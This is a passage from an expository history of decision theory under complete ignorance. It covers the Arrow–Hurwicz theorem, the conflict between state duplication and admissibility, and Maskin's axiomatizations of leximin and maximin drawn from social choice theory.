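Between G and H, the largest regrets are 5 and 10, so the chooser prefers G. Between H and K, they are 6 and 8, so the chooser prefers H. Between K and G, they are 5 and 9, so the chooser prefers K. The chooser therefore has no best act, because each one is worse than one of the others.

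## 1951–1972: Hurwicz and Arrow show that only the best and worst outcomes can count

One step in Milnor's proof of the maximin theorem shows that acts with the same worst outcome and the same best outcome must tie. Hurwicz wanted that result for its own sake. In 1951 he wrote a series of short notes for the Cowles Commission, an American economics research institute, including the three pages that introduced his weighted average of best and worst. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew recounts this history in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* and concludes from the surrounding notes that Hurwicz cared less about the weighted average than about the whole class of rules that depend only on an act's best and worst outcomes. Hurwicz's first characterization of that class, from the end of the year, was rather inelegant, and Arrow seems to have helped him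 tidy it.

The polished version appeared two decades later as Arrow and Hurwicz (1972), *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, an eleven-page paper in a volume of essays in honour of the economist G. L. S. Shackle. In the introduction to a reprint under the same title, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) present the paper as a characterization of complete ignorance. They wanted properties under which nothing known in advance singles out any state. The theories of subjective probability due to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage start from a fixed list of states, and within them the only way to express complete ignorance is to give every state the same probability. Arrow and Hurwicz instead require a rule to work for any list that the chooser might draw up, and one of their properties governs how its choices on different lists must fit together. They thought this brought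 them closer to Shackle, who had described an investor as weighing one salient gain against one salient loss.

### The four properties

Arrow and Hurwicz define a decision problem as a menu of acts that share a list of states. A rule picks one or more optimal acts from every menu. They label their properties A to D, and the table uses Maskin's restatement of them.

| Property | Requirement | Illustration |
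| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Consistent choice | When a menu shrinks but keeps at least one of its optimal acts, the optimal acts of the smaller menu are exactly the old optimal acts that remain. | If (1, 1) is optimal among (1, 1), (0, 3) and (4, 0), it stays optimal when (4, 0) is gone. |
| B. Symmetry | Relabelling acts or states makes no difference to which acts are optimal. | On the menu (0, 1) and (1, 0), both acts are optimal. |
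| C. Deletion of repetitious states | Deleting a state makes no difference if every act on the menu gives the same outcome there as in some state that remains. | (0, 1, 1) against (1, 0, 0) comes out like (0, 1) against (1, 0). |
| D. Weak dominance | If an act is optimal, so is any act on the menu that is at least as good in every state. | If (1, 2) is optimal and (1, 3) is on the menu, (1, 3) is optimal too. |

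Property A is the ordering axiom in terms of choices, so the optimal acts on any menu are the ones that rank highest. Property C is state duplication, and it applies only when the copies have the same outcome as each other under every act on the menu. The second and third states in the illustration therefore stop being copies once (0, 0, 1) is added to the menu, and Property A is needed to extend the result from the smaller menu to the larger one.

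Property D is the weakest dominance principle on Maskin's list. It is so weak that a rule under which every act is always optimal satisfies all four properties. Pettigrew's version of the axioms includes strict dominance, which excludes that rule.

### The theorem and its proof

Hurwicz and Arrow proved that a rule has properties A to D if and only if it ranks acts solely by their worst outcome m and best outcome M, and never lowers an act's rank when either one is raised.

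For the proof, take any act on n states. By symmetry we can put its worst outcome first and its best outcome last without changing its rank. It then lies between two simpler acts:

| Act | State 1 | Each state from 2 to n − 1 | State n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper bound | m | M | M |
| Given act | m | something from m to M | M |
| Lower bound | m | m | M |

By weak dominance, the given act ranks no higher than the upper bound and no lower than the lower bound. It remains to show that the two bounds tie.

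1. With two states, (m, M) ties with (M, m). Swapping the labels of the states turns each act into the other and leaves the menu as it was. A rule that picked only the first act would therefore also have to pick only the second.
2. Split the second state into n − 1 copies. By state duplication, (m, M, ..., M) ties with (M, m, ..., m).
3. Swapping the first and last states turns (M, m, ..., m) into (m, ..., m, M), so these tie by symmetry.
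4. By transitivity, (m, M, ..., M) ties with (m, ..., m, M). These are the upper and lower bounds.

An act that lies between two tied acts must tie with both. The same is true of every other act whose worst outcome is m and whose best is M, so all these acts tie with one another.

Two acts with different extremes can be compared by replacing each with its upper bound, which gives (m, M, ..., M) and (m′, M′, ..., M′). The states after the first are copies of one another, so state duplication reduces the comparison to the two-state acts (m, M) and (m′, M′). A ranking of two-state acts therefore determines every comparison, however many states there are. If m is at least m′ and M is at least M′, then by weak dominance the first act ranks at least as high as the second.

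The converse is easier to prove. Relabelling or copying states does not change an act's worst or best outcome, and improving some of its outcomes cannot lower either one. Any rule that chooses the top-ranked acts in a ranking of this kind therefore has all four properties.

Pettigrew's proof is nearly the same, but he merges states that make no difference to the acts, whereas Hurwicz deletes copies. Pettigrew finds it remarkable that such weak-looking axioms restrict the chooser so much. With a thousand states, the chooser must be indifferent between an act that gives 1 in one state and 0 in the other 999 and an act that gives 0 in one state and 1 in the other 999. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) extends the result to choosers who know only the set of possible outcomes of each act, so the result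 does not depend on having states.

### Which rules belong to the class

Maximin ranks acts by m, maximax by M, and the Hurwicz rule by αM + (1 − α)m. Each score depends only on m and M and never falls when either rises, so all three rules have properties A to D.

Pettigrew points out that the class is larger than this, because the weights can change with the worst and best utilities or with the difference between them. For example, someone who regards any utility below zero as ruin could score an act by its worst outcome if ruin is possible, and by the midpoint of its best and worst outcomes if it isn't. On this rule, (−1, 100) scores −1, (1, 3) scores 2, and (1, 100) scores 50.5. No fixed α reproduces these scores, but the rule belongs to the class because raising m or M never lowers the score.

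Another member, which Ben Larbi and his co-authors discuss, ranks acts by their worst outcomes and breaks ties by their best outcomes. It resembles leximin, but the two rules can break the same tie differently. Between (2, 2, 9) and (2, 5, 5), it favours the first act because 9 is more than 5, while leximin favours the second. No rule in the class can favour the second act, because the first has the same worst outcome and a higher best one.

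Maskin shows that if a rule in this class also satisfies strict dominance and linearity, then for some fixed α it picks only acts with the highest Hurwicz score. This result doesn't require Milnor's continuity axiom. Adding that axiom only stops the rule from breaking ties between acts with the same score, as the worst-then-best rule does when α is 0.

Leximin and the Laplace rule are outside the class because both rank (0, 1, 1) above (0, 0, 1), though these acts have the same worst outcome, 0, and the same best outcome, 1. Both rules choose from a single ranking that ignores labels and respects dominance, so they satisfy properties A, B and D and violate only state duplication. Minimax regret violates property A instead, because its rankings depend on the menu.

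### Four axioms that cannot all hold

In *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, Pettigrew considers two acts (m, n, M) and (m, n′, M), where n′ is larger than n and both lie between m and M, such as (0, 1, 10) and (0, 9, 10). The second act is better in state 2 and equal elsewhere, so admissibility requires ranking it higher. Awkwardly, every rule in the theorem's class ranks the two acts equally, because they have the same best and worst outcomes.

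Ordering, symmetry, state duplication and admissibility are therefore inconsistent. The proof needs only three acts and two outcomes, with 1 better than 0:

1. By symmetry, (0, 1) ties with (1, 0). Splitting the second state in two, state duplication ties (0, 1, 1) with (1, 0, 0).
2. By symmetry again, (1, 0, 0) ties with (0, 0, 1).
3. By transitivity, (0, 1, 1) ties with (0, 0, 1).
4. But (0, 1, 1) beats (0, 0, 1) in the second state and equals it in the other two, so by admissibility it ranks strictly higher.

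The numbers stand only for a better and a worse outcome, so the conflict arises whether utility is ordinal or cardinal. It also doesn't depend on continuity, convexity or linearity. Giving up column linearity therefore doesn't remove it, although doing so does remove the conflict within Milnor's own list of axioms.

Pettigrew and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson reached it independently. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, states it as an impossibility theorem about five conditions, because he replaces ordering with two conditions, transitivity and what he calls expansion consistency, which is Milnor's row adjunction. His three acts are (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1). State duplication can establish a tie between the first two only when no other act is available, since the second and third states have different outcomes under (2,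 2, 1). Expansion consistency preserves the tie when the third act is added.

Giving up completeness, the part of ordering that requires an answer to every comparison, doesn't remove the conflict unless one also weakens symmetry. Without completeness, a chooser could leave (0, 1) and (1, 0) unranked instead of treating them as tied. Gustafsson doesn't assume completeness, but his version of symmetry requires a tie. He argues that when two acts differ only by a swap of two states, for any advantage one act has, the other has an equal one, and he sees no rational basis for refusing to compare them.

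### What the rules do with the three acts

Maximin, leximin and the protective criterion each resolve the conflict differently.

| Comparison | Maximin | Leximin | Protective criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1, 1) against (1, 0, 0) | Tie | (0, 1, 1) higher | Tie |
| (1, 0, 0) against (0, 0, 1) | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| (0, 1, 1) against (0, 0, 1) | Tie | (0, 1, 1) higher | (0, 1, 1) higher |
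| Axiom given up | Admissibility | State duplication | Ordering |

Maximin ranks all three acts equally because each has a worst outcome of 0. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof therefore hold for maximin, but step 4 does not. The same is true of the Hurwicz rule, which gives every act a score of α.

Leximin sorts the outcomes of the acts into (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), so it ranks the first act above the other two, and step 1 fails for leximin. With two states it ranks (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally, as symmetry requires, but splitting the second state breaks the tie. The Laplace rule gives the same ranking, with averages of ⅔, ⅓ and ⅓.

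The protective criterion drops the states in which two acts agree. It drops nothing when comparing (0, 1, 1) with (1, 0, 0), and both have a worst outcome of 0, so they tie. When comparing (1, 0, 0) with (0, 0, 1), it drops the second state, which leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), and these also tie. When comparing (0, 1, 1) with (0, 0, 1), it keeps only the second state, where the first act is better by 1 to 0. Steps 1, 2 and 4 therefore hold under the criterion, but the inference in step 3 fails because the criterion's indifference is not transitive. A chooser who starts with (0, 1, 1) and accepts any swap she is indifferent about could exchange it for (1, 0, 0) and then for (0, 0, 1), which she ranks below (0, 1, 1).

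Giving up transitive indifference may be acceptable. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, argue that only the best and worst outcomes can count in Arrow and Hurwicz's theory because it requires indifference to be transitive. Congar and Maniquet, in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, require only strict preference to be transitive. State duplication and a strong form of dominance are then compatible, and adding two further axioms leaves only three rules, including the protective criterion.

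Someone who assigns probabilities rejects symmetry, though she can accept ordering, state duplication and admissibility. Suppose she thinks the two original states equally likely, and splits the second into two parts with probability ¼ each. Then (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) are both worth ½ and still tie, but (0, 0, 1) is worth only ¼, so step 2 fails. The proof uses symmetry twice, first to treat the first state as equal to the whole of the second, and then to treat it as equal to only part of the second. A person with probabilities can't accept both uses, but someone completely ignorant has no reason to reject either, because all she can say about the likelihood of the part is that it's no greater than that of the whole.

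Gustafsson argues that symmetry does not amount to assuming that the states are equally likely, since maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule also satisfy it. These rules give the same result as assuming equal probabilities when two acts are mirror images of each other, but not in general.

### Whether splitting a state should matter

The best argument for state duplication is that anyone can split a state at will. The farmer's wife, about to bet on a state she knows nothing about, can always divide it according to whether it is raining in Peru. Suppose she uses leximin to choose between two acts with outcomes (0, 1) and (1, 0), which tie. If she divides the second state this way, the acts become (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and the first wins. If she divides the first state instead, they become (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and the second wins. She can therefore make either act win by choosing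 which state to divide, even though the rain affects neither act's outcome and she has learned nothing.

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks this kind of dependence is fatal to the Laplace rule. According to Gustafsson, Binmore holds that a completely ignorant person has no reason to count duplicates of a state as separate, equally probable possibilities. Binmore considers five axioms indispensable for choice under ignorance: state duplication, ordering, symmetry, row adjunction and strict dominance. Maximin satisfies all five. The conflict arises only when admissibility replaces strict dominance.

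An example from Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, shows an unwelcome consequence of the axiom. Two people find a discarded plastic bag in a park, and one offers the other a bet. If the bag contains a red tetrahedron with "R.H.S." written on it in green ink, she pays a penny, and otherwise she receives a million pounds. Under maximin, she should refuse, which is why Schwarz thinks maximin is terrible. The mirror-image bet pays a million pounds if the tetrahedron is there and costs a penny if it isn't. If the only two states are "tetrahedron" and "no tetrahedron", the two bets tie by symmetry. State duplication then keeps them tied however many other possible contents she lists. If she lists an empty bottle, a sandwich wrapper and a glove as separate states, leximin and the Laplace rule both rank the original bet higher, as nearly everybody would.

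A defender of state duplication can reply that nearly everybody knows something about litter. A person who finds the original bet obviously better must think a lettered tetrahedron is less likely to be present than absent, so she isn't completely ignorant, and the axiom is meant only for people who are. I think this reply succeeds, but it implies that the axiom applies to few people.

Counting possibilities can also lead to bad choices. In another of Schwarz's examples, someone who has seen a thousand ravens, all black, can win £1 by betting correctly on whether the next one is black. If she lists each colour as a separate state and gives the states equal weight, she will bet against black, because most of the colours aren't black. Someone who rejects state duplication therefore has to explain which list of states is right.

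### The search for the right list

Gustafsson argues that Binmore's objection proves too much. If sensitivity to the list of states refutes the Laplace rule, it also refutes every other rule that satisfies Gustafsson's remaining conditions, which he finds too plausible to give up. So he would drop state duplication, and he accepts that someone must find a principled way to draw up the list.

Gustafsson suggests distinguishing two states exactly when some possible act has different outcomes in them. Two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. The test has to cover all possible acts, because if it covered only the available ones, making a new act available could lengthen the list of states and so change the ranking of the old acts. Gustafsson concedes that the number of states would probably become enormous. However a state is split, there is nearly always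 a possible act with different outcomes in the parts, such as a bet on rain in Peru in the example above. The test makes the list of states independent of the chooser's whims, but the list would be too long for anyone to write down.

Schwarz doubts that the proposal is coherent, since the numbers of states involved are probably infinite. He has more hope for Roger White's idea that two states deserve equal probability exactly when the evidence is neutral between them. Someone who has seen a thousand black ravens does not have neutral evidence about the next one, so this version avoids the bad bet. But Schwarz observes that it requires the chooser to form degrees of belief and act on them. Someone whose evidence supports nothing cannot use a list that depends on what the evidence supports.

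Giving equal probability to each possible outcome of an act, instead of to each state, doesn't help either. Splitting a state then no longer matters, but the rule violates admissibility. Gustafsson shows this with the acts (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1). Both have the possible outcomes 1 and 2, so both average 1.5, although the second act is at least as good in every state and better in one.

Pettigrew also gives up state duplication, but without adopting equal probabilities. He wanted a rule of Hurwicz's kind for choosing one's degrees of belief before any evidence comes in, and came to think that looking only at the extremes was too narrow. His generalized Hurwicz rule sorts an act's utilities from worst to best, multiplies each by a fixed weight for its place in the order, and adds them up. With weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, (0, 1, 1) scores ½, and both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) score ¼. If every weight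 is above zero, the rule satisfies admissibility.

However, one of Pettigrew's axioms for this rule is too strong. It requires that if a ties with b and c ties with d, then a + c ties with b + d. By symmetry (0, 1) ties with (1, 0), and it also ties with itself. Adding (0, 1) to each gives (0, 2) and (1, 1), which would then have to tie, and they do so only if the best and worst outcomes have equal weight. Together with symmetry, the axiom excludes every generalized Hurwicz rule except the Laplace rule. Limiting the axiom to acts that rank the states in the same order would remove the problem, and his proof needs only this weaker version.

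### Whether dominance needs a strict preference

The argument for admissibility is that an act such as (0, 1, 1) has an advantage over (0, 0, 1) and no disadvantage. Gustafsson thinks the same reasoning supports strict dominance, so anyone who accepts strict dominance, as Binmore does, should also accept admissibility.

An act that is better in every state is certain to leave the chooser better off, but one that is better in some states and equal in the rest might leave her exactly where the other act would have. People who assign probabilities are often indifferent in the second case, because they give no weight to states with probability zero. A completely ignorant chooser can't say that the states where the acts differ have probability zero, or that they have any particular positive probability. A defender of maximin could argue that an advantage the chooser knows so little about is not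 a reason for a strict preference.

This defence seems weak to me. The chooser listed the state because she thinks it possible, and she loses nothing by taking the better act if the state turns out not to be the true one. Mosquera and colleagues instead defend maximin as part of a theory of cautious choice, in which the chooser wants to avoid disasters rather than look for the best act, as a rational chooser in the usual sense would. Caution explains why she would consider worst outcomes first, but not why she should be indifferent to everything else once she has secured the best worst outcome, since (0, 1, 1) is no riskier than (0, 0, 1) in any respect.

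Philosophers have also disputed admissibility on other grounds, as well as most of Gustafsson's other conditions. Schwarz mentions arguments that risk-averse people may violate admissibility and that polite people may violate expansion consistency. For example, a guest who won't take the last apple will take one when there are two, so the second apple changes how he ranks taking an apple against taking nothing. But Schwarz notes that the conflict also arises for someone who cares only about her own immediate pleasure, not about risk or manners, so these exceptions, even if genuine, do not resolve it for her.

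In practice maximin's failure is mild. The rule never ranks a dominated act above the act that dominates it, and a user who notices the dominance can pick the better one. Building that choice into the rule is harder. Luce and Raiffa proposed removing dominated acts first, but this makes indifference intransitive.

On balance, the case for admissibility is stronger than the case for state duplication, because the argument for admissibility holds on any list of states. State duplication is compelling only when nothing favours one list over another. But anyone who keeps admissibility, symmetry and ordering for that reason has to say which list she is using, and a completely ignorant person may be unable to do so.

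Splitting a state can reverse the Laplace rule's ranking of two acts, as it did with (6, 2) and (0, 5). Leximin ranks (6, 2) higher however the states are split, because its worst outcome remains 2 and the other's remains 0. The choice of list can affect leximin's ranking of two acts only if they have the same worst outcome.

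## 1976–1979: Leximin receives its own axioms

None of the theorems of Milnor, Chernoff, Hurwicz and Arrow singles out leximin. The axioms that do came from social choice theory, the part of economics that studies how to rank policies by how well off they leave each person. In the 1970s economists in this field were debating the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible, and several proved theorems about leximin as a rule for treating people fairly. Maskin then replaced people with states, which turned these results into theorems about choice under ignorance.

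### Rawls's principle and Hammond's equity axiom

In social choice, (1, 5) describes a policy that gives one person a welfare of 1 and another 5. Maximin ranks policies by the welfare of whoever is worst off. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), Sen observes that this can violate even the Pareto principle, which favours any change that helps somebody and harms nobody. Maximin ties (1, 5) with (1, 9), although the second person is better off under (1, 9) and the first is no worse off. Sen had described the refinement that breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst off in 1970, and in the 1976 paper he called it leximin for brevity.

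The economist Peter Hammond supplied the axiom that made leximin easy to characterize. His equity axiom applies when two people disagree about two policies, everyone else is indifferent, and one of the two people is worse off than the other under both policies. The worse-off person's preferred policy must then rank at least as high as the other policy. So (2, 3) must rank at least as high as both (1, 5) and (1, 500). Bosmans and Ooghe describe this as approving any transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one, however much is lost in the transfer. According to *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), which uses a restricted version of the axiom, Hammond generalized and strengthened an equity axiom that Sen had proposed in 1973.

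Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule with three properties, which Bosmans and Ooghe list as anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, so it corresponds to symmetry. Strong Pareto is admissibility with persons in place of states. Maximin satisfies anonymity and Hammond equity but not strong Pareto.

### From two people to a billion

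Sen wanted axioms that would expose leximin's weak points, so he began with only two people. The policies (4, 5) and (1, 6) can be compared through a third, (2, 3). The equity axiom ranks (2, 3) at least as high as (1, 6), because the first person is worse off under both and prefers (2, 3). Both people prefer (4, 5) to (2, 3), so (4, 5) ranks above (1, 6). The same argument settles any other conflict between two people in favour of the worse off. Sen found this appealing as long as nobody can compare the sizes of gains and losses. If those sizes can be compared, a large loss to one person might reasonably outweigh a tiny gain to the other.

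He was much less comfortable with larger groups. Suppose three people face a choice between (3, 4, 6) and (1, 5, 7).

1. Compare (3, 4, 6) with (2, 5, 6). The third person is indifferent, and the first is worse off than the second under both policies. The first person prefers (3, 4, 6), so it ranks at least as high.
2. Compare (2, 5, 6) with (1, 5, 7). Now the second person is indifferent, and the first is worse off than the third under both. The first person prefers (2, 5, 6), so it ranks at least as high.
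3. By transitivity, (3, 4, 6) ranks at least as high as (1, 5, 7), although two of the three people prefer (1, 5, 7).

Sen repeats this argument, adding one person at a time, until the worst-off person overrides everybody else in a community of any size. He doubts that this makes sense in a community of a billion people where everyone else is on the opposite side. Each step looks harmless because only two people are in conflict. Separability connects the steps by assuming that the verdict on two people stays the same when indifferent people are present. Hammond (1979) proved a general version in *Equity in Two Person Situations*. If choices are equitable whenever only two people are in conflict, they are equitable in the same sense when any number of people are in conflict. Leximin is one of the senses of "equitable" that his theorem covers.

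### Equity as a consequence of ordinality

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, derived the priority of the worse off instead of assuming it. Besides strong Pareto and anonymity, they assumed that how two policies compare depends only on people's welfare under those two. They added separability and an axiom called coordinality, which requires the ranking to stay the same when one increasing transformation is applied to everybody's welfare. Coordinality is ordinality for people. It allows the judgement that one person is better off than another, but it makes the size of the difference irrelevant.

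Under these axioms, either the worse-off person wins every two-person conflict or the better-off person does, because only the order of the numbers counts, not the gaps between them. Someone who ranks (2, 3) above (1, 4) must also rank it above (1, 100), since the four numbers are in the same order. The rule is leximin if the worse off always win and leximax if the better off always do. Leximax compares the best off first, then the second-best off, and so on. To exclude it, d'Aspremont and Gevers added the axiom that the rule isn't leximax.

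D'Aspremont and Gevers also adapted Milnor's theorem about the Laplace rule to characterize utilitarianism, which ranks policies by total welfare. They mainly replaced coordinality with the axiom that adding a different constant to each person's welfare does not change the ranking, much like Milnor's column linearity. Leximin therefore depends only on comparisons of welfare levels, while utilitarianism depends only on comparisons of gains and losses. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought it unnatural to allow one kind of comparison and forbid the other, and asked which rules would remain if both were allowed.

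Gevers and Deschamps (1978), in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, proved that the only rules satisfying strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and linearity are leximin, leximax and utilitarianism, the last possibly with an added tie-breaking rule. Linearity requires only that the ranking not depend on the common zero point and unit of welfare. Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, restates the theorem and shortens the proof.

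Sakamoto's proof centers on an exchange rate, r, which is the number of units a better-off person must gain to make up for one unit lost by a worse-off person. By linearity, r is the same at every level and scale of welfare. With three people, the rate is r between the worst off and the middle person, and r again between the middle person and the best off, so it is r × r between the worst off and the best off. But separability lets us ignore the middle person, which makes the rate between the other two r, so r × r = r. If r is 1, the rule is utilitarianism. If r is 0, it is leximax, and if no gain is ever large enough, it is leximin. These axioms therefore rule out giving the worse off double weight or any other moderate priority.

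### Maskin's translation

Maskin matched each part of a social choice problem with a part of a decision problem.

| Social choice | Choice under ignorance |
| --- | --- |
| Person | State |
| Policy | Act |
| A person's welfare under a policy | The utility of an act's outcome in a state |
| Anonymity | Symmetry |
| Strong Pareto | Admissibility |
| Elimination of indifferent individuals | Separability |
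| Coordinality | Ordinality |
| The rule is not leximax | Weak pessimism |

The separability axiom was new to the theory of choice under ignorance. It lets the chooser ignore states in which two acts do equally well, even if both have a good outcome in one of those states and a bad outcome in another.

Ordinality requires the chooser to pick corresponding acts from two tables whenever one table can be turned into the other by replacing outcomes in a way that keeps their order across all acts and all states. This follows if she knows only how the outcomes rank. If she also knows how much better one outcome is than another, the axiom requires her to ignore that information.

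A single choice, such as (2, 2) over (0, 3), is enough to satisfy weak pessimism, which is also new. This makes it look like the mildest axiom, but ordinality extends that choice to any outcomes ranked in the same order. Since 0, 0.01 and 1,000,000 have the same order as 0, 2 and 3, anyone who takes (2, 2) over (0, 3) must also take (0.01, 0.01) over (0, 1,000,000). Most people would accept the first choice and reject the second. Ordinality does not allow that combination, so the objection is to ordinality and not to weak pessimism.

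These are Maskin's theorems about the two rules. The third column gives his assumption about the number of outcome levels, counting equally good outcomes as one level.

| Theorem | Axioms | Levels of outcome | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Ordering, symmetry, admissibility, separability, ordinality | One, or at least countably infinitely many | Leximin or leximax |
| 11 | Ordering, symmetry, admissibility, separability, ordinality, weak pessimism | One, or at least countably infinitely many | Leximin |
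| 13 | Ordering, symmetry, admissibility, separability, ordinality, weakened state duplication | Any number | Leximin or leximax |
| 14 | Ordering, symmetry, admissibility, separability, ordinality, weakened state duplication, weak pessimism | Any number | Leximin |
| 15 | Ordering, symmetry, strict dominance, continuity, state duplication, ordinality, weak pessimism | Any number | Maximin |

Theorems 10 and 11 follow from the work of d'Aspremont and Gevers once states stand in for people.

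### Why the number of levels matters

The three-person argument about (3, 4, 6) and (1, 5, 7) used (2, 5, 6) as an intermediate step, in which the first person's welfare lies between 1 and 3. If there are only a few levels of outcome, such intermediate acts may not exist. Suppose every outcome is bad (0), middling (1) or good (2). Leximin ranks (1, 1, 1) above (0, 2, 2), but deriving this from choices that involve only two states at a time would require an outcome between 0 and 1.

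A rule other than leximin can therefore satisfy all the axioms of Theorem 11 on this scale. One such rule scores level 0 (bad) as 0, level 1 (middling) as 0.6 and level 2 (good) as 1, and ranks acts by their total score. It is weakly pessimistic because it ranks (1, 1) above (0, 2), by 1.2 to 1. But it also ranks (0, 2, 2) above (1, 1, 1), by 2 to 1.8, while leximin ranks them the other way. The rule satisfies ordinality because the three levels cannot be reassigned without changing their order, and acts that use only two levels are ranked by how often the better one occurs.

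Maskin makes the point with a different rule, which follows leximin except that it ranks (0, 2, 2) above (1, 1, 1), even when the acts also share outcomes in further states. He checks that this rule is transitive with three states, but with six states it produces a cycle. It ranks (0, 2, 2, 0, 2, 2) above (1, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2), (1, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2) above (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) above (0, 2, 2, 0, 2, 2). His example therefore violates ordering, but the scoring rule shows that his conclusion is right.

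To do without the assumption about levels, he adds a weakened form of state duplication. The chooser may delete a copy of a state only if no outcome of one act is exactly as good as any outcome of another, in the same state or a different one. The acts (0, 2) and (1, 1) meet this condition, so duplicating the second state must not change how they compare. This excludes the scoring rule, which reverses its choice when the acts become (0, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1).

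Leximin satisfies the weakened axiom because acts that share no level of outcome have different worst outcomes. Leximin ranks such acts by their worst outcomes alone, and copying a state cannot change these. Leximin stops treating the acts (0, 1) and (1, 0) as equal when a state is split, but the weakened axiom doesn't apply to them because they share outcomes. The Laplace rule fails even the weakened axiom because it reverses its ranking of (6, 2) and (0, 5) when the second state is split into three.

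### How the proof of Theorem 13 works

Maskin begins with two-state acts in which one act's outcomes lie between the other's, such as (3, 4) and (1, 5). If one such pair tied, then by ordinality all such pairs would tie, so (3, 4) would tie with both (1, 5) and (2, 6). By ordering, (1, 5) would then tie with (2, 6), but admissibility forbids this because (2, 6) is better in both states. So either the narrower act always wins or the wider act always wins.

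Suppose the narrower act is always preferred. The acts (2, 3, 5) and (1, 6, 8) can illustrate the remaining steps. Leximin ranks the first above the second.

1. Lower the 3 to 2 and raise the 6 to 8. By admissibility, the first act gets worse and the second gets better. So if (2, 2, 5) still beats (1, 8, 8), the original first act beats the original second act.
2. By symmetry, rearrange (2, 2, 5) as (5, 2, 2). Each act now has the same outcome in state 3 as in state 2, and the acts share no outcomes. The weakened axiom lets us delete state 3, which leaves (5, 2) and (1, 8).
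3. Rearrange (5, 2) as (2, 5). It is narrower than (1, 8), so it wins.

If the acts have outcomes in common, we use symmetry to line these up and separability to delete them. For example, (2, 2, 9) and (2, 5, 5) become (2, 9) and (5, 5). Comparing the worst outcomes that remain gives the same result as comparing the sorted lists at the first place where they differ, so the rule is leximin. If the wider act is always preferred, the same argument with best outcomes in place of worst gives leximax, which Theorem 14 excludes by adding weak pessimism.

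### Maximin from one cautious choice

Theorem 15 derives maximin without convexity, the axiom Milnor's theorem relies on. Arrow and Hurwicz had shown that, under ordering, symmetry, state duplication and the dominance axioms, the ranking of acts depends only on their worst and best outcomes. Weak pessimism requires the chooser to make at least one cautious choice, such as (2, 2) over (0, 3). Ordinality then requires her to prefer any act whose outcomes lie strictly between another's worst and best. Otherwise, the act with the better worst outcome also has a best outcome at least as good, so dominance favours it. The chooser therefore always prefers the act with the better worst outcome.

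Continuity is needed only for acts with the same worst outcome. For every positive whole number k, (1/k, 4) ranks above (0, 9) because its worst outcome is better. As k grows, (1/k, 4) approaches (0, 4), so by continuity (0, 9) cannot rank above (0, 4). By weak dominance, (0, 9) also cannot rank below (0, 4), so the two acts tie, as they do under maximin.

Theorem 15 needs outcomes that can come arbitrarily close to one another, although Maskin counts it as an advantage that the theorem makes no assumption about the levels of outcome. If outcomes come in separate steps, such as bad (0), middling (1) and good (2), continuity excludes nothing, because no outcome can be approached more and more closely by others. On this scale, the rule that breaks maximin's ties by the best outcome satisfies all the theorem's axioms. It takes (1, 1) over (0, 2), as maximin does, but it also ranks (0, 2) above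 (0, 1), which maximin ranks equally.

### The two lists side by side

Leximin and maximin share four defining axioms: ordering, symmetry, ordinality and weak pessimism. Adding admissibility and separability gives leximin (Theorem 11), while adding strict dominance, continuity and state duplication instead gives maximin (Theorem 15). In the table below, "holds" marks an axiom that a rule satisfies but its theorem doesn't list.

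| Axiom | Leximin (Theorem 11) | Maximin (Theorem 15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering | defining | defining |
| Symmetry | defining | defining |
| Ordinality | defining | defining |
| Weak pessimism | defining | defining |
| Admissibility | defining | fails |
| Separability | defining | fails |
| Strict dominance | holds | defining |
| Continuity | fails | defining |
| State duplication | fails | defining |

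*Separability.* Maximin ranks (2, 2) above (1, 5). If both acts also give 0 in a third state, maximin ranks the resulting acts, (2, 2, 0) and (1, 5, 0), equally. The preference for the first act disappears because of a state in which the chooser can't affect the outcome. Leximin ranks the first act higher in both cases. A defender of maximin could reply that the rule is about guarantees, and neither act now guarantees more than 0. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the chooser should be indifferent between the acts when she still has her reasons for preferring (2, 2) in the first two states.

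Leximin violates continuity. It prefers (1/k, 1/k) to (0, 1) for every positive whole number k, because 1/k is more than 0. As k grows, the first act approaches (0, 0), but leximin prefers (0, 1) to (0, 0). Sakamoto shows that no rule can satisfy continuity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity together. Strong Pareto and Hammond equity together rank (1 + ε, 2) above (1, 3) for every ε between 0 and 1, so continuity would require (1, 2) to rank at least as high as (1, 3). But strong Pareto ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2). Maximin satisfies Hammond equity and continuity but not strong Pareto.

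Maximin's continuity offers little protection against small errors in the utilities, though the possibility of such errors is one reason to want continuity. Suppose the acts are (x, 1) and (0, 9), where x is close to 0. Both rules take the first act if x is slightly above 0 and the second if it is slightly below. They differ only when x is exactly 0, where maximin ties the acts and leximin takes (0, 9). Under maximin the choice therefore passes through a tie as x changes sign, but an error that changes the sign of x changes the choice under either rule.

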